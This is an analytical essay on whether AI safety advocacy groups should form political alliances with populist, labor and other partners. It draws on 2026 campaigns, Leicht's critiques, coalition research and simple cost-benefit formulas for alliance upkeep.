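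Evidence suggests that extinction is a poor recruiting message. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites a preregistered experiment in which 3,467 British adults read about different AI harms. Extinction did worst at making people willing to act, scoring 14 out of 100. The same essay contrasts the 300 people at the London march with a petition against a data center in one small Pennsylvania town, which gathered over 1,800 signatures. Signing is much easier than marching, so the comparison exaggerates the difference, but the petition did stop the data center.

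Events since April count against some of McCoy's claims. McCoy said that talk of extinction would not bring hundreds of people to a protest, but PauseAI's rally in November drew about 1,000, two months after warnings of extinction led to a surge in its membership. Safety and populist super PACs also outspent the industry's, although unions and Anthropic supplied part of the safety and populist groups' money, which tends to support McCoy's point about allies.

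More familiar grievances may not mobilise people as well as McCoy hopes either. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* reports experiments that tested competing political stories about AI, automation and the economy in several countries. The stories changed which policies people preferred, but made them less likely to take political action and less willing to support extreme petitions. However, someone who already lives next to a building site may react differently from someone who reads a political message about jobs.

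McCoy's argument holds up best on the need for votes. In the fight over the state-law ban, AI safety groups could offer an argument but could not deliver the votes of four Republican senators.

### Fixed demands and invisible progress

The policy writer Anton Leicht makes the most developed case against such alliances in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025). The essay argues against building a popular movement, which is larger and more permanent than a temporary alliance, and only some of its premises apply to both.

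Leicht starts from the premise that nobody yet knows which AI policies will prove useful. A movement formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, or around a limit of 10<sup>25</sup> calculations for training a model, would now be demanding something unworkable. Experts can drop such a demand quickly, but the members of a mass movement measure success by it, so a change can feel like a betrayal. Leicht's example is the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, which united people with very different complaints behind one policy but could not easily move them on to another.

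Campaigners were more flexible in 2026 than Leicht's argument implies. The protesters outside Anthropic in November wanted a ban on AI that autonomously builds more powerful AI, which is a more specific demand than a general pause. PauseAI's conditional pause isn't tied to a particular model or amount of computing, so it doesn't go out of date in the way Leicht describes. Leicht's premise fits data center bans better, because a ban that a town adopts now may come too late to affect the compute for 2027.

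A temporary alliance avoids much of this problem because it ends with the vote, and the next alliance can make a different demand, but someone has to recruit the partners again.

Leicht also argues that progress on AI risk is invisible. Road-safety campaigners can move from seat belts to car design to speed limits while still agreeing on the goal, because they can count deaths, but nobody can measure a fall in the risk of extinction. Some apparent victories might even do harm. For instance, a company might stop releasing its most advanced models but keep using them internally, where outsiders would learn less about them.

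This premise looks right, and countable successes can make the problem worse. Opponents of data centers won almost all the local votes in November 2026, but the industry kept building. An AI safety group that reported those votes to its donors as progress on extinction risk would mislead them. The problem is smaller when an alliance only wants to block a bill, since everyone can see whether the bill passed.

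### Capture

Leicht's third premise is that easier causes will take over. A movement that recruits people through their dislike of large companies, or their worries about discrimination and the environment, may end up working mainly on those subjects. Leicht (2026) argues in *Press Play To Continue* that nearly every partner has more members and a bigger lobby than AI safety groups do, so if the alliance had to concede something in a negotiation, it would give up the details that only AI safety groups want. The result might be a pause on data centers without limits on what companies develop internally, or without the export controls needed to keep chips in the country.

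Leicht thinks such a pause would be worse than none, because money, researchers and chips would move to countries where voters have less control. The premise that a partner can capture a law doesn't require a claim this strong, since a captured law could be useless without being harmful.

By the spring, signs of capture had appeared. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* called AI safety concerns "a very junior partner" in the coalition. When Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez presented their moratorium bill, Sanders talked about extinction at length, but Ocasio-Cortez used the word "existential" for problems such as deepfakes and electricity costs. The bill required AI to be "safe" and "effective" without defining either term. Sanders's adviser Faiz Shakir accused established AI safety groups of "coziness around AI development".

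The partners also have their own ambitions. Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026) saw the data center protests as the working-class coalition the left had long dreamed of, one that could reshape American politics. For a socialist magazine, the moratorium is a way to build that coalition, while AI safety groups want the coalition's help in getting a moratorium.

Later events point partly the other way. The superintelligence bill that Sanders and Casar presented in September was much closer to what AI safety groups want than the moratorium bill had been. Even the moratorium bill included a ban on exporting advanced chips to countries without comparable safeguards, as a commenter on *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* pointed out. Sanders is only one senator, however, and Transformer had asked whether the populist left would still worry about extinction once Ocasio-Cortez succeeded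 him as its leader, which is not yet known.

*Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* argues that a movement against AI is forming anyway, so AI safety groups should help steer it. It also argues that Leicht's fear is oddly specific, since AI safety groups would need enough influence to make a pause popular but too little to affect its terms. Leicht agreed in the comments that the movement would happen, but said the danger was to the reputation of the extinction argument. A small partner could damage its own position without being able to change a much larger movement.

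Leicht has the stronger argument, because a small group's conduct affects its own reputation far more than it affects a large coalition's bill. But the group can also keep the right to oppose a bad bill. In June 2026, for example, AI safety groups rejected a preemption draft written partly to meet their concerns. None of the seven AI cases shows an AI safety group abandoning its own aim, though partners have so far taken over the agenda of some speeches and bills.

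### Sponsored support

According to Leicht, the state-law ban failed because senators believed the public's opposition was genuine. If AI safety donors had spent the previous year building groups on the populist right, the ban's supporters could have dismissed the public's phone calls as a paid campaign. Senior officials in the Trump administration were already watching where AI safety money went. Leicht feared that once they found sponsored groups, they would also stop believing that unsponsored public concern was genuine.

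In 2026 David Sacks and other investors attacked Humans First as a front for effective altruists or socialists. The industry's sponsorship can backfire too. Transformer reported that some child-safety groups left the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition when they realised that OpenAI was paying for it.

Sponsorship can discredit the group that receives the money, but it hasn't discredited public opposition to AI more broadly. Trump signed the order on voluntary reviews soon after the Humans First letter, and many Democrats campaigned against technology companies or data centers. It would be hard to persuade a candidate that donors had invented the Indiana farmers' objection to a building 300 yards away. The public's dislike of AI is now too widespread for opponents to attribute all of it to sponsorship.

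The radical flank experiments give some support to Leicht's related worry about guilt by association. In 2026 Leicht added that the moratorium had no moderate version that anyone could benefit from, because centrist Democrats such as Mark Warner and John Fetterman had rejected the whole idea within hours. By September, though, Cruz and Klobuchar, both outside their parties' flanks, were discussing a bill that would let the government block unsafe frontier models. The moratorium may have had nothing to do with those talks.

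### Narrow groups as an alternative

Leicht prefers a mix of narrow organisations to a movement. Each would have one real constituency and its own issue. The model is Encode, which combined youth advocacy with work on laws against child sexual abuse material. Similar groups could speak for workers or artists. Their short agendas would leave less room for capture, and their mistakes would do less harm to AI safety organisations because the public wouldn't see the groups as part of the same cause. The organisations could still help each other "from policy fight to policy fight".

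That last phrase nearly describes a temporary alliance, so Leicht is arguing more against merging with other causes than against working with them. The coalition that beat the state-law ban looked much like what Leicht recommends.

The plan has two weaknesses. An opponent can placate narrow groups one at a time, as Cruz tried to do with exemptions for children and musicians. The plan is also in tension with Leicht's own warning about artificial support. If AI safety donors fund groups that the public doesn't recognise as part of AI safety, a journalist who traces the funding will have a newsworthy story. The plan is safest when a group already has its own members and names its funders.

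In *Seductive Salience*, Leicht (2026) goes further and recommends keeping policies that need precision out of public debate altogether. Leicht argues that once voters care about an issue, the economy and the general political mood shape the policy more than its merits do. Leicht wants experts from the companies and AI safety groups to settle frontier rules quietly, and expects the threat of harsher rules from populists to persuade companies to compromise. But that threat is only credible if somebody builds a popular campaign. After the 2026 midterm campaign, it may also be too late to settle the rules quietly.

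### Research on lobbying coalitions

*When Diversity Works* (Junk, 2019) tested whether mixed coalitions get more of what they want, using 122 lobbying coalitions on 50 issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Junk expected diverse membership to show policymakers that different interests agree, but also to make cooperation harder and perhaps put members' reputations at risk.

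More diverse coalitions were significantly more successful than coalitions of similar groups when many lobbyists were working on an issue, but less successful when fewer were. Junk's explanation is that a contested issue makes policymakers more afraid of a backlash and gives coalition partners more reason to overcome their differences.

AI is now a contested issue, so the finding supports forming mixed alliances. However, it is only a correlation found in Europe. A reasonable demand may attract both diverse supporters and the government's agreement, in which case the supporters' diversity explains little of why the government agreed.

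*Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (Dwidar, 2021) examined comments co-signed by organisations on nearly 350 rules that US federal agencies proposed between 2005 and 2015. Agencies favoured recommendations from coalitions of different kinds of organisation, but not from bipartisan coalitions or business-dominated ones. Larger and better-funded coalitions had more influence. Coalitions also had more influence when the issue attracted less attention, which is the opposite of the pattern described above.

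The two studies differ in place, method and who makes the decision. A legislator may need proof that voters will accept a law, while an agency official may mainly want useful comments on the wording. An AI safety group could therefore need a broad, vocal alliance to get a law through Congress and a smaller, more expert one when an agency turns the law into rules. Dwidar later followed more than 1,700 coalitions in social justice campaigns. In *Power to the Partners*, published in Stanford Social Innovation Review, she concludes that coalitions succeed systematically only when they have varied specialties and a structure that helps members learn and adapt.

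Robin Phinney's *Strange Bedfellows* (2017) is a qualitative study of organisations with little power that spoke for poor Americans in the years before the 1996 welfare reform, so it offers no success rate to compare with Junk's. Phinney argues that these groups made up for their lack of resources by working with very different partners. Together they pooled their resources and showed legislators that they had wide support. The groups chose their partners issue by issue.

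One dispute from that period shows why this selectiveness matters. Republicans proposed a "family cap", which would have denied extra benefits to women who had another child while on welfare. Abortion opponents feared the cap would lead to more abortions, and anti-poverty groups feared it would make children poorer. Moderates removed it from the Senate's bill in September 1995, but Congress still passed the wider reform the next year. As with the state-law ban, groups with opposing views could agree to oppose a clause without agreeing on what the law should say.

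Current American politics makes such selectiveness harder. *Counterproductive interest group polarization* (Grossmann, 2025) discusses Jesse Crosson's finding that interest groups increasingly take positions outside their own field to keep a party's coalition united. This may lose them the broader support they need to pass laws. Accepting the populist left's November offer, which bundled AI with health benefits and schools, would lead AI safety groups to do the same.

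### A test for a proposed alliance

A simple inequality can show what a decision depends on. Form the alliance if

Δp × B > q × L + c

where

- Δp is how much the alliance adds to the chance of winning;
- B is the value of the win;
- q is the chance of a break that does damage;
- L is the loss from such a break;
- c is the cost of upkeep.

All the values have to be in the same unit, which can be anything as long as the group uses it throughout. Rearranging gives the highest acceptable risk of a break:

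q = (Δp × B − c) / L

Suppose the alliance raises the chance of winning by ten percentage points (Δp = 0.1), the win is worth 100 units and upkeep uses 2. The expected gain is 10, or 8 after upkeep. If a damaging break would do 20 units of harm, the alliance is worth forming as long as the chance of such a break is below 8/20, or 0.4. If the harm would be 40, the limit falls to 0.2.

These two limits also show how one group can make a decision that is bad for the others. Suppose a scandal would make the group lose 20 and other AI safety groups lose another 20. If the group counts only its own loss, it will accept a 30% risk, although the limit for AI safety as a whole is 20%. Leicht's complaint that protesters expose other organisations to blame is about this kind of loss to other groups.

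The value of a win depends heavily on how long it lasts. A statute usually stays in force after the alliance that passed it has dissolved, but a company can drop a pledge once nobody is pressing it, as Anthropic did with its unilateral commitments to pause. Suppose the alliance lasts one year, and the win is worth 20 for each year it stays in force.

| How long the win lasts | B | Highest acceptable q if L = 20 | Highest acceptable q if L = 40 |
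|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year (a pledge that ends with the alliance) | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 years | 40 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 5 years | 100 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 10 years (a durable statute) | 200 | 0.9 | 0.45 |

With these numbers, the benefit of a pledge that ends with the alliance only offsets the upkeep, so the alliance isn't worth forming if there is any risk of a bad breakup. A ten-year statute makes an alliance worth forming even if it will probably break up badly, provided the loss from the breakup is 20. In practice, a pledge may outlast the alliance because the company has its own reasons to keep it, and a state can weaken its own statute, as Colorado did.

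Durability helps only if the rule is good. If the rule makes AI more dangerous, as Barnett feared the artists' policies might, B is negative and the rule does more harm the longer it lasts. No alliance to pass such a rule is worth forming, however loyal the partners are.

The campaign against the state-law ban does well on this test. The contest was close enough for a small contribution to matter, and the alliance needed to hold for only about six weeks. But the victory was not secure, because Congress could propose the ban again and soon did. Passing the Sanders–Casar bill would be a much larger win, but if an alliance raised the bill's chances by only one percentage point, a win worth 100 would bring an expected gain of 1, which is less than the alliance's upkeep of 2.

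Whether an alliance is worth forming also depends on when powerful AI is expected to arrive. If it arrives in 2027, a law's later years may matter little, and a pledge that takes effect next month could be worth more than a better law that takes effect in the autumn. If it takes ten years, the group should be much more willing to accept a difficult partner to get a law that will last.

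## How much effort upkeep deserves

The inequality for deciding whether to form an alliance treats upkeep as fixed. But a group can choose how much effort to put into an alliance, and that effort may affect how long its partners stay.

### What upkeep consists of

Most upkeep is staff time. Alliance for Secure AI's *External Affairs & Coalitions Associate (Labor and Grassroots)* (2026), a job advertisement, lists typical duties: maintaining relationships with union leaders, running working groups, organising sign-on letters and tracking what partners currently want.

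Much of this work falls to go-betweens whom both sides trust. Sociologists call them "coalition brokers" or "bridge builders", and Van Dyke and Amos (2017) consider them essential to forming coalitions in their research review, *Social movement coalitions*. They also save effort. Thirty organisations form 435 pairs, and any pair can fall out. If all thirty deal with one trusted go-between, that person has only thirty relationships to maintain. But the alliance then depends on someone who may change jobs.

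Partners also have to share expenses and agree on wording. Concessions can be a greater burden than either, although they don't appear in any budget. The Ogoni, an indigenous people in Nigeria, won the support of Greenpeace and Amnesty International by playing down their main goal, indigenous rights and autonomy, and emphasising pollution and economic exploitation. An AI safety group that spends a year talking about jobs to please a union makes a similar sacrifice. Different motives may also make bargaining harder. Public Welfare Foundation (2025) cites a study in which coalition members offered better terms to people who shared their ideology.

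A group also has to answer publicly for its partners. Questions about an actual partner would be harder to dismiss than those Holly Elmore faced about the attack on Sam Altman's home.

### What upkeep costs in staff

Campaigns rarely publish what they spend on allies, so job advertisements are the best public guide. In August 2026, Future Matters' *Senior Strategist, AI Governance Field Coordination* (2026) offered $132,675 to $163,190 a year, plus benefits, for someone to coordinate American groups working on AI governance. Future Matters runs a standing group for leaders of more than 30 AI advocacy organisations. If the strategist worked only on that group, the salary would come to about $4,900 a year per organisation.

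The leaders' own time costs more. If 30 leaders each spend an hour a week on the group, their time adds up to most of another full-time job, at senior pay.

The grant-maker Founders Pledge funded this work because more than a hundred safety organisations were responding separately to each major AI release, duplicating effort and missing opportunities. These organisations already work on the same subject, so keeping a union or a conservative campaign group in an alliance with them could take more effort.

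Some AI safety groups have hired people for coalition work. Americans for Responsible Innovation advertised for a full-time director of coalitions in 2026, according to the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Coalitions Director*. The Alliance for Secure AI wanted someone to work only with labor, but its advertisement gave no salary. ControlAI's *(US) Policy Advisor* combines building coalitions with developing policy and meeting politicians, so the cost of the coalition work can't be separated.

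Smaller groups can't afford specialists. Encode's *Senior Operations Manager* says the group has seven staff and plans to have up to 20 within eighteen months. One full-time coalition worker would be a seventh of its current staff. PauseAI UK's annual budget is roughly one salary at Future Matters, yet *One year of PauseAI UK* reports that the group is also building a coalition to support a law on AI companies' liability. PauseAI's *Roadmap and Funding Scenarios* lists artists, parents, climate activists and unions as possible allies, in the same set of tasks as podcasts and short videos.

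Remmelt Ellen's 2023 funding request is still the closest thing to a public cost estimate for an alliance between groups with different motives. It covered only one person's time, so it doesn't show what a working alliance would cost.

### What keeps coalitions together

*Coalitions of Contention* (Levi and Murphy, 2006) compares successful and unsuccessful attempts to build coalitions for the 1999 Seattle protests against the World Trade Organization. It studies "event coalitions", which organisations form for a specific protest. Common interests and a shared way of describing the problem were necessary but not sufficient. Representatives also had to expect a benefit from pooling resources and make credible promises to deliver their share and settle disputes. This suggests that small promises partners can keep are more useful than an ambitious joint plan.

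Other coalitions are formal, named alliances that last for years. According to Van Dyke and Amos, their members need more ideological agreement because they attend meetings and plan together. Less agreement is enough for a brief or casual alliance. In the late nineteenth century, three American groups campaigned for pure food. Farmers feared big business in the East, temperance campaigners thought impure food led to drinking, and a consumers' league appealed to women's role in protecting the household. Their different reasons helped broaden the coalition. By contrast, members of a formal antiwar coalition in the Netherlands argued over strategy and messages, which made it harder to mobilise people.

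Public Welfare Foundation's *Coalition Conditions for Success* (2025) concludes that "coalitions of convenience" may be most useful for quick mobilisation. More meetings could therefore harm an alliance between groups with different motives by giving them more chances to discover their disagreements.

Staff can matter a great deal in a long alliance. The Wisconsin Labor Environmental Network lasted ten years, largely because unions supplied support staff and means of communication. It collapsed after those resources declined, although ideological differences and poor communication also contributed. The decline in resources may have been a sign that the unions were losing interest.

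Researchers know much more about how coalitions form than about how long they last. Van Dyke and Amos found too few studies of how a coalition's structure affects its survival, and few studies of right-wing coalitions. It is also hard to tell whether regular meetings help a coalition last, because partners who get along will probably both meet more often and stay together longer, even if the meetings contribute nothing.

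### A coalition that ended in five days

A well-organised coalition can still collapse quickly. *Global Justice Protesters Respond to the September 11th Terrorist Attacks*, by Gillham and Edwards, follows the Mobilization for Global Justice, a coalition of unions, churches, environmental groups and anarchists. It was planning protests against the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund in Washington in late September 2001.

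The coalition, which had issued its first call for partners in March, put a lot of work into upkeep. Representatives met weekly, and 14 working groups had their own email lists. Members could decline to endorse events they disliked. The AFL-CIO, for example, sponsored the legal march but not the civil disobedience planned for the same day.

The coalition's largest members had called a press conference for 11 a.m. on September 11 to present its demands. After that morning's terrorist attacks, the AFL-CIO decided to withdraw, and on September 13 it shared its decision with the other organisers of the legal events. They agreed to keep any withdrawals quiet until September 17 and announce them together, but the AFL-CIO announced its exit on September 14. Several large environmental and aid organisations followed before the coalition could hold an emergency meeting, and on September 16 the coalition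 cancelled the protests.

The groups that left first were mostly those whose main goals were different, such as unions and environmental organisations. They had spent months distinguishing themselves from the radicals, but Gillham and Edwards think that after the attacks the press, the public and even the groups' own members would have missed the distinction. The most radical groups stayed because their supporters would have seen withdrawal as selling out.

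More meetings would not have prevented this. An attack that killed thousands of people is an extreme case, but it suggests that separate brands, like those PauseAI UK used in London, may fail in a crisis, when a group most needs them.

### Four forms of cooperation

The cost of upkeep depends mainly on how closely the groups work together and for how long.

| Form | Example | Upkeep | Damage if it breaks |
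|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel campaigns without contact | Much of the MAGA populists' campaign against the state-law ban | Almost none | Little, though critics may still link the groups |
| One joint event | The London march | Some weeks of organisers' time | Bad publicity, usually brief |
| Campaign for one vote | The civil society coalition against the state-law ban | Weeks or months, with constant contact near the end | Possibly a lost vote |
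| Standing organisation | The Wisconsin Labor Environmental Network | Staff and leaders' time for years | Loss of shared staff and contacts; disputes over money and the name |

Parallel campaigns take little effort to maintain and are easy to leave, but the groups may duplicate work or contradict each other, which one phone call about timing might prevent.

Groups can divide the work even when they hold an event together. Van Dyke and Amos cite a comparison of 14 protests in which turnout was higher when one organisation led the planning and the others concentrated on recruiting. This arrangement also requires fewer meetings, but it gives the lead organisation more control over the speeches.

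A limited alliance can be enough for a single vote. *Foul Weather Friends* describes how Idaho's teachers' union and a separate group of community members defeated three education laws in a 2012 referendum. They deliberately kept their organisations apart, which gave them some protection. Both were defending schools, so they probably had more in common than an AI safety group has with most of its partners.

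A standing organisation suits groups that already agree on most things and expect to work on many decisions together. Groups with different motives are usually better off campaigning together on a single vote, because a standing organisation takes the most upkeep and requires the most agreement.

### How much to spend

Suppose that an alliance is worth v for each month it operates and has a constant chance h of breaking at the end of each month. It operates in the first month for certain, in the second with a probability of 1 − h, in the third with a probability of (1 − h)², and so on. Its expected value is therefore

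v + v(1 − h) + v(1 − h)² + … = v/h

If an alliance's monthly value v is 10 and its monthly risk of a break h is 0.10, the alliance is worth v/h = 100. Upkeep that reduces h to 0.08 raises this to 125. But the group has to continue the upkeep for as long as the alliance lasts, which is now 12.5 months on average, so the extra 25 justifies effort worth at most 25/12.5 = 2 a month. In general, upkeep that reduces the risk of a break by a fifth justifies effort worth at most a fifth of the alliance's monthly value.

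Upkeep can't prevent breaks caused by outside events, such as a developer withdrawing its project or a party winning an election. If such events account for six of the ten percentage points of monthly risk, even perfect upkeep would reduce h only to 0.06, so it could be worth no more than 4 a month. Few of the earlier alliances ended in a quarrel, so upkeep can probably prevent only a small share of breaks.

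A deadline changes the calculation. Suppose the vote is in three weeks and having the partner's support on the day is worth 100. If the alliance has a 10% monthly risk of ending, it has about a 93% chance of lasting until the vote. Reducing the monthly risk to 8% raises that chance by only 1.4 percentage points, so the reduction is worth about 1.4 in total.

The risk of losing the partner may be much higher if opponents are about to offer it a deal. If the deal has a 40% chance of winning the partner over, and a lawyer's quick analysis would halve that chance, the analysis reduces the risk by 20 percentage points. In the last weeks before a vote, a group should therefore put more effort into watching for such offers than into general goodwill. The Institute for Law & AI's overnight analysis of the Blackburn–Cruz compromise served as upkeep of this kind.

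After the vote, maintaining an alliance is worth only what it adds to the next campaign. Suppose there is a 30% chance of needing the same partner within a year, and that staying in touch would save 20 units of recruiting effort. Upkeep is then worth 6 units of effort for the year, or 0.5 a month, which would justify an occasional phone call but not a coordinator. If the chance were 90%, the limit would rise to 1.5 units a month. The opponents of the state-law ban faced another attempt at preemption within five months, so their chance of needing each other again was clearly high.

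The v/h formula also leaves out the damage from a bad break. In this model every alliance breaks eventually, so upkeep only delays the damage. If the damage would be 30, arrangements that reduce it to 10 are worth 20. That is almost as much as the 25 gained by reducing h from 0.10 to 0.08, and the arrangements might take only a few days to prepare.

### Planning the end

An end date lets partners separate without having to explain why, and the alliance continues only if they decide to extend it. But an opponent who knows the date can wait for it, and legislatures often postpone votes, so the alliance may end before the vote takes place. The partners could instead agree to stop after the vote, and set a later date on which the alliance ends anyway unless they all renew it.

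A written ask makes clear what the partners have not agreed to support, but it can also make an alliance slow to respond to events. In September 2001, some members of the Mobilization wanted to endorse peace marches, but the coalition couldn't contact its sponsors around the world quickly enough to get their consent. The need for consent was inconvenient for the organisers, but it protected sponsors who had agreed only to oppose the World Bank and the IMF. An alliance that expects last-minute amendments should decide in advance who can approve a change and how quickly they must answer.

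Concessions require partners to give up less if they can still disagree in public. An AI safety group could say that a partner's claim about water was wrong and still support the same permit rule. Opponents would quote the disagreement, but they could do more damage if they discovered that the group had privately doubted the claim. The one limit should be that a partner tells the others before accepting a separate deal on their shared demand, even if they can't stop it.

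If a partner misbehaves and reporters call, having a statement ready about what the groups do and don't have in common saves hours. A partner may find such a statement insulting, so each group could openly prepare one about the other. The AFL-CIO's early announcement suggests that a promise to wait and leave together is unreliable under pressure. It is more realistic to let any member leave at once and ask only that it phone the others first.

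None of these arrangements can guarantee a clean break, because outsiders may ignore the written limits. They are worth having mainly because they take little effort.

### Whether trust can be reused

The calculations so far may undervalue upkeep, because a relationship built for one campaign can help with another. Van Dyke and Amos cite a study of Win Without War, a coalition against the Iraq war, which found that past collaborations and the connections of five key activists explained which organisations joined. Partners can also influence each other's views. Over time, members of the Wisconsin network took up issues they had previously had no position on. An AI safety group might hope that a union would similarly come to care about humans losing control of AI.

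Short timelines strengthen this argument. The Mobilization had been organising for almost six months when the attacks ended it, and groups might have much less time in an AI emergency. Money spent on introductions now could therefore be worth much more than the formula implies.

Distrust from a badly managed alliance can make the next one harder to form. In 2001, members of the Mobilization refused to support one group's antiwar march partly because that group had made decisions at earlier protests without consulting its partners.

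The relationships may also end up serving a different cause. *Spillover or Spillout* argues that the American global justice movement was weak after 2001 partly because its activism moved into domestic protest, especially against war. The activists' skills and contacts were still useful, but less so to anyone who had invested in them to change trade policy.

A change in the issues people care about can also spoil years of goodwill. Feminists for Life, which opposed abortion, had worked with other feminist organisations on the Equal Rights Amendment and on violence against women. After *Roe v. Wade* made abortion a central issue for feminists, it increasingly struggled to find partners. Closer contact also raises the risk of capture, because a safety group that might lead a union to worry about extinction could also take on the union's priorities.

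On this evidence, personal contacts are the best ties to maintain over the long term, because they take little effort and don't commit a group to a partner's other policies. An AI safety group should know whom to call at each important partner, put most of its effort into the weeks before a vote, and do little more than stay in touch afterwards. A full-time coordinator makes sense for an organisation running several campaigns at once, or for many organisations sharing the cost. A group as small as PauseAI UK would usually do better relying on a go-between whom someone else employs.
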